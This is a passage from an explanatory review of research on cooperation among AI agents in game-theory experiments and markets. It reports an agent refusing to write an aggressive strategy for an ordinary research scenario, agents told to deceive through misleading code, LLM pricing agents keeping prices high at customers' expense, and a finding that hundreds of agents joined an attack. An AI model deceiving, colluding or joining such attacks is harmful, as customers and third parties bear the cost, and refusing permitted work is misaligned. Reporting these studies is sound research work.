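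Contributing an equal share works well among copies of the same model but can fail in mixed groups. Six copies of Gemini reached the target in every game. When one copy of Qwen replaced a Gemini player, the group succeeded in 11 of 30 games. Qwen typically contributed 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the last, so a group aiming for exactly 120 units fell 2 short. Groups of Claude or Grok contributed enough extra to cover this shortfall.

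Huynh and colleagues then used the payoffs to calculate which model would spread if agents copied those who earned more. In a population of six, where everyone plays in the same game, Qwen did best. All players in a game face the same chance of loss, so whoever contributes least has the highest expected payoff. At a 90 per cent risk of loss, this selection lowered the groups' success rate to 47 per cent, from 76 per cent if each model were equally likely to fill the group.

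In a population of 30, with groups of six drawn at random, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk. Some groups contain several copies of Qwen and miss the target, which lowers Qwen's average. At 90 per cent risk, six copies of Qwen keep only about 2 units each on average, while six copies of Gemini keep 20. The winner changes when the population grows to just seven or eight agents, and can also change if one of the five models is left out.

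Huynh and colleagues found that a larger population helped cooperation, while Willis and colleagues found that larger groups hurt it. The results are compatible because Huynh and colleagues kept the group size at six, so each player's contribution mattered just as much in the larger population.

### How much depends on the design

The researchers chose the attitudes and their starting shares in the prisoner's dilemma studies, so the results don't show how often real users would ask for aggression. Starting with equal shares also gave cooperation an initial advantage, since two of the three attitudes produced similar strategies. The same instruction produced very different behaviour depending on the model. With the Default prompt, Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies never cooperated, while those from Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated with each other in 41 per cent of their moves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often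 refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario about academic researchers, so Willis and colleagues changed the scenario to commercial engineering.

The models' training text probably includes a great deal about TFT. Willis and colleagues found that even the Prose prompt, which avoids the language of game theory, led to familiar game-theoretic strategies. In some cases, the experiment amounts to a contest between textbook rules. For example, when Qwen3-Max's aggressive Default strategies met its cooperative ones, the aggressive strategies averaged 1.004 points per round and the cooperative ones 0.999. ALLD and either TFT or Grim would average exactly the same scores over 1,000 rounds. In a Moran process with only ALLD and TFT, ALLD should win 1 per cent of runs when it starts with four of the 12 players and 20 per cent when it starts with eight. Qwen's aggressive strategies won 1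 and 19 per cent.

Chance also plays a large part in a population of 12. Suppose an aggressive player always earns a fraction r of what the others earn. If i of the N players start out aggressive, the chance that aggression takes over is

(1 − r⁻ⁱ)/(1 − r⁻ᴺ).

For Claude Sonnet 4.6's refined strategies, r is about 0.913. The formula gives aggression a 22 per cent chance of taking over when it starts with four of the 12 players and a 54 per cent chance when it starts with eight, close to the 23 and 59 per cent in the simulations. In a population of 120 with the same starting shares, its chances would be less than 0.1 per cent and about 3 per cent. More simulation runs would give a more precise estimate for 12 players, but they wouldn't show what would happen with more players or a new set of strategies.

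Small changes to a prompt can matter more than the choice of model. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told pairs of identical models to play strategically and maximise their payoffs. When a bulleted list replaced a paragraph with the same meaning, GPT-5.2's cooperation rate over ten rounds fell by 76 percentage points. The same change shifted cooperation by about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. Changing how the prompt displayed past moves had little effect.

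Those models chose each move, so the figures may not apply to written strategies, but the prompt mattered for those too. In the May study, when the population started with an aggressive majority and there was no noise, aggression won an average of 24 per cent of runs with the Default prompt and 51 per cent with each of the other two prompts. By company, the average ranged from 32 per cent for OpenAI to about 50 per cent for Google. Zúñiga Bolívar concluded that the company was the best predictor of the outcome, but in this condition prompt style made a bigger difference.

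Many of the models were small or inexpensive versions, and companies have since released stronger ones. Results for one model may not apply to its successor. In runs that started with an aggressive majority and had no noise, aggressive strategies won 66 per cent of the time with ChatGPT-4o's Default strategies and 22 per cent with GPT-5.4 Mini's.

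## Rules that change how populations of AI agents behave

No strategy wins in every population, but the people who run a marketplace or platform can change the rules so that cooperating earns a higher payoff than defecting, or change which agents take part. These measures can work even if every agent pursues only its own payoff, but they can also help agents cooperate at other people's expense.

### Names that last

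Tit-for-tat (TFT) can retaliate only against a player it recognises. In a match expected to last ten rounds, a player that always defects (ALLD) earns 14 points against TFT. If the defector could return under a new name after every round, TFT would treat it as a stranger each time and cooperate. The defector would earn 50 points, and TFT would do no better than a player that always cooperates (ALLC).

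Players could defect against all strangers, but two players who did so would never start cooperating, and would earn 10 each instead of 30. A platform could instead charge for replacement names. A player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 points and needs a new name only if another round follows, which happens 90 per cent of the time, so a charge above 2/0.9, or about 2.2 points, removes the gain. Honest newcomers also pay it if the platform can't tell them from returning defectors.

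If players keep the same names, a platform can also publish each player's record, so that players can respond to what a stranger did to others. But in this record, a defection against a cooperator looks the same as a justified punishment. Adding the records of the stranger's earlier partners would help players tell the two apart, but it would also give them much more to interpret.

### Mediators and contracts

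Mediators and contracts can make cooperation worthwhile even in a single round. A mediator is a third party that moves on behalf of any player who delegates to it, following a rule that everyone knows in advance. Suppose the rule is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. The table shows what a player earns with the usual payoffs.

| Player's choice | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
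|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating never earns less than defecting, and it earns 2 points more if the other player also delegates. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who alone switches to delegating gains nothing.

A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator will pay the cooperator 3 points. The defector keeps 2 of the 5 points, and the cooperator ends up with 3. Cooperating now earns 3 whatever the other player does, while defecting earns 2 or 1, so cooperation is dominant. The contract works only if somebody can enforce the payment and the players value something they can transfer.

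### How the mechanisms compare

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts using six language models and four games. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. Every model was told to maximise its own points. The repeated games lasted five rounds on average, and the models could see the three most recent rounds. For mediators and contracts, the models wrote proposals, voted on them and played under the winning proposal.

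The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0 per cent (everyone defects) to 100 per cent (everyone cooperates). The last column shows the average after 1,000 steps of the replicator dynamics, starting from equal shares of the six models.

| Mechanism | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | – |
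| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium, although those that depend on repeated meetings require players to be likely enough to meet again. The large differences between the mechanisms therefore come from how the models played. Contracts often worked once one model made a good proposal, because the others only had to recognise and accept it. With reputation, every model had to interpret a new partner's record in every round.

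The models used those records badly. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet, and they defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had just defected. Each punishment then appeared as a defection on the punisher's own record. Scores were slightly lower with information about earlier partners, which should have helped, but the difference was within the margin of error. Reputation worked better when future rounds were less likely, the opposite of what theory predicts. In the donor game described earlier, some populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned over several generations to use reputation well, so the failure may not be general.

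Contracts produced the highest average but divided the gains unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without step-by-step reasoning averaged 114 per cent, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, because other models paid it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56 per cent. Contracts were the only mechanism under which GPT-4o and the small model Qwen3-30B failed to coordinate in a stag hunt, which suggests that weaker models had trouble using them.

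The near-perfect scores after selection don't establish that cooperation would withstand new entrants. Selection removed models that used the mechanisms poorly, such as GPT-4o, but no new models could enter. Similarly, a population of TFT players can cooperate until ALLC spreads by drift, which lets defectors invade. The rankings also changed with the population. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B came second when all six models had equal shares, but second to last once selection had changed those shares.

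### Programs that read each other's code

If players submit programs and each program can read the other's code before moving, cooperation can be an equilibrium without a mediator, a contract or a second round. Suppose both players submit this program:

*Cooperate if the other program is identical to this one. Otherwise, defect.*

Both programs cooperate, and each player earns 3. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing only her own program, so the pair is a program equilibrium, a concept that Moshe Tennenholtz analysed in 2004.

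Checking for identical code is a stronger form of recognition than the Southampton team's opening code words, because anyone who copies the entire program also copies its cooperation. But one extra space makes two otherwise identical programs defect. Researchers have designed programs that don't require identical text and instead cooperate if they can prove certain facts about the other's code. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so reading code makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it.

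Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first checked whether language models understand such code. They asked models whether each of 239 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library would cooperate for ten rounds against ALLC. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84 per cent when every name in the code was scrambled. Models did worse on strategies that make random choices.

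They then had the model Kimi K2 write programs for two games, the iterated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins of two colours on a grid, and a player loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of her colour. Each match had ten stages. Before each new stage, the model could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the model one of three aims:

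- **Payoff maximisers** try only to get the highest score.
- **Cooperative payoff maximisers** do the same without deceiving or exploiting the opponent.
- **Deceptive payoff maximisers** use deception where it helps, including misleading code.

The researchers then ran the replicator dynamics on the average payoffs between the types. In the Coin Game, plain payoff maximisers took over from every mixed starting point. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. As with TFT and ALLD, the starting shares determined which type took over.

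These results provide little evidence about program equilibrium itself. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less later. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler and closer to TFT, so much of the cooperation probably came from ordinary reciprocity. An equilibrium also requires that no other program could do better, but the calculation compared only three types, all written by one model. The experiments also assumed that players run the code they show, which a platform would have to guarantee.

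### Many copies of one model

A platform can also change the mix of agents by limiting how many run on the same model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Using copies of one model can reduce miscoordination, but can also make collusion easier and cause many agents to fail at once.

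Suppose each of five agents succeeds at its part of a job 90 per cent of the time. The table compares agents that fail independently with copies that always succeed or fail together.

| The group needs | Independent agents | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| All five to succeed | 59% | 90% |
| At least three to succeed | 99% | 90% |

Copies do better when every agent has to do its part, and worse when the group relies on some agents to make up for the failures of others. Real copies fall between the two columns, because they receive different information and their output is partly random. In the collective-risk game described earlier, copies of Gemini reached the target together and copies of Qwen missed it together.

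METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents joined one attack on another company. This shows that agents can also coordinate harmfully on a large scale, but it does not test repeated-game theory.

### Cooperation at the customers' expense

Payoff tables omit the effects on everyone who isn't playing. Even in the original story, the suspects' silence helps them but hurts the prosecutor's case. Competing sellers face a similar dilemma, since each gains by undercutting the other but both earn more if neither does. When they cooperate, their customers pay higher prices.

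Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple learning programs could reach high prices without communicating. Two sellers each chose among 15 prices in every period and remembered only the last pair of prices. Both used Q-learning, which keeps an estimated value for each price in each situation and updates it after every period:

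new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation).

Here α is the learning rate and δ, which was 0.95, is the weight on the future. Calvano and colleagues measured the result as

(actual profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit).

This came to between 70 and 90 per cent across the learning settings tested. If one seller cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to high prices. Programs made only modest extra profits if they couldn't remember past prices, and so couldn't punish, or if they gave the future little weight.

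The main objection was that the programs learned too slowly. At the midpoint of their settings, they needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, which is about 590 days for a seller who changes prices every minute and more than 2,300 years for one who changes them daily. Prices began to rise much earlier, but few firms would accept such a long period of random experiments.

### Pricing by language models

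Language models don't need that training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, showed two GPT-4 agents recent prices and told each to maximise its firm's long-run profit. Within 300 periods, their prices were above the competitive level, though neither of two versions of the instructions suggested colluding. Prices were higher with the version that stressed profit again than with the one that mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, and profits with the first version were close to a monopolist's.

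Fish and colleagues also tested why the agents kept prices high. They went back to earlier points in the matches and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so concern about price wars was at least part of the cause. They report that the main results also hold with the newer GPT-5.2.

The most direct objection is that these experiments mostly pair identical agents, while real competitors use different systems. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed "patient" agents, but not "short-sighted" ones, to maximise profit over a long period.

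| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One large and one small model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences between sellers often lowered prices, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model led and the smaller one followed. The result for patience may not show that diversity itself lowers prices. Two short-sighted agents priced at about the competitive level, and the mixed pair's 10 per cent is roughly halfway between the two matched pairs, so having one less patient seller could explain it. Fish and colleagues also report that high prices survived when firms used different pricing algorithms,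 so mixing systems does not reliably prevent high prices.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market where collusion should be harder, because the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. It tests every pairing of seven standard learning programs, including each with a copy of itself. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings without a program called UCB had reached competitive prices, compared with 5 of the 7 that included it. Two copies of UCB kept prices near the maximum.

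Whether language models kept prices high depended on how Bichler and colleagues deployed them. Agents that set one price every period and saw the full history, including the rival's prices, kept prices high when paired with agents deployed the same way. Agents that saw only summaries of their own profits, and every 25 periods chose a range of prices and a probability for each, moved towards competitive prices. When the researchers mixed deployments, one agent sometimes held a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost. The deployments differ in several ways at once, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters most. But because deployment affected prices, a regulator who examines only the model and its instructions could miss the cause of high prices.

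High prices alone don't prove collusion either. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that the law generally requires an agreement, so programs that never communicate can usually keep prices high legally. The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed looking for strategies that reward high prices and punish low ones. But *Learning to Charge More* also describes Q-learning programs that can settle on high prices in a way that tests for punishment might miss.

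Evidence from real markets is scarcer. Hammond and colleagues list German petrol stations as a case of algorithmic collusion. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Assad and others, which found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted it. That pattern fits the idea that similar sellers coordinate more easily, though we can't tell from it what strategies their software used.
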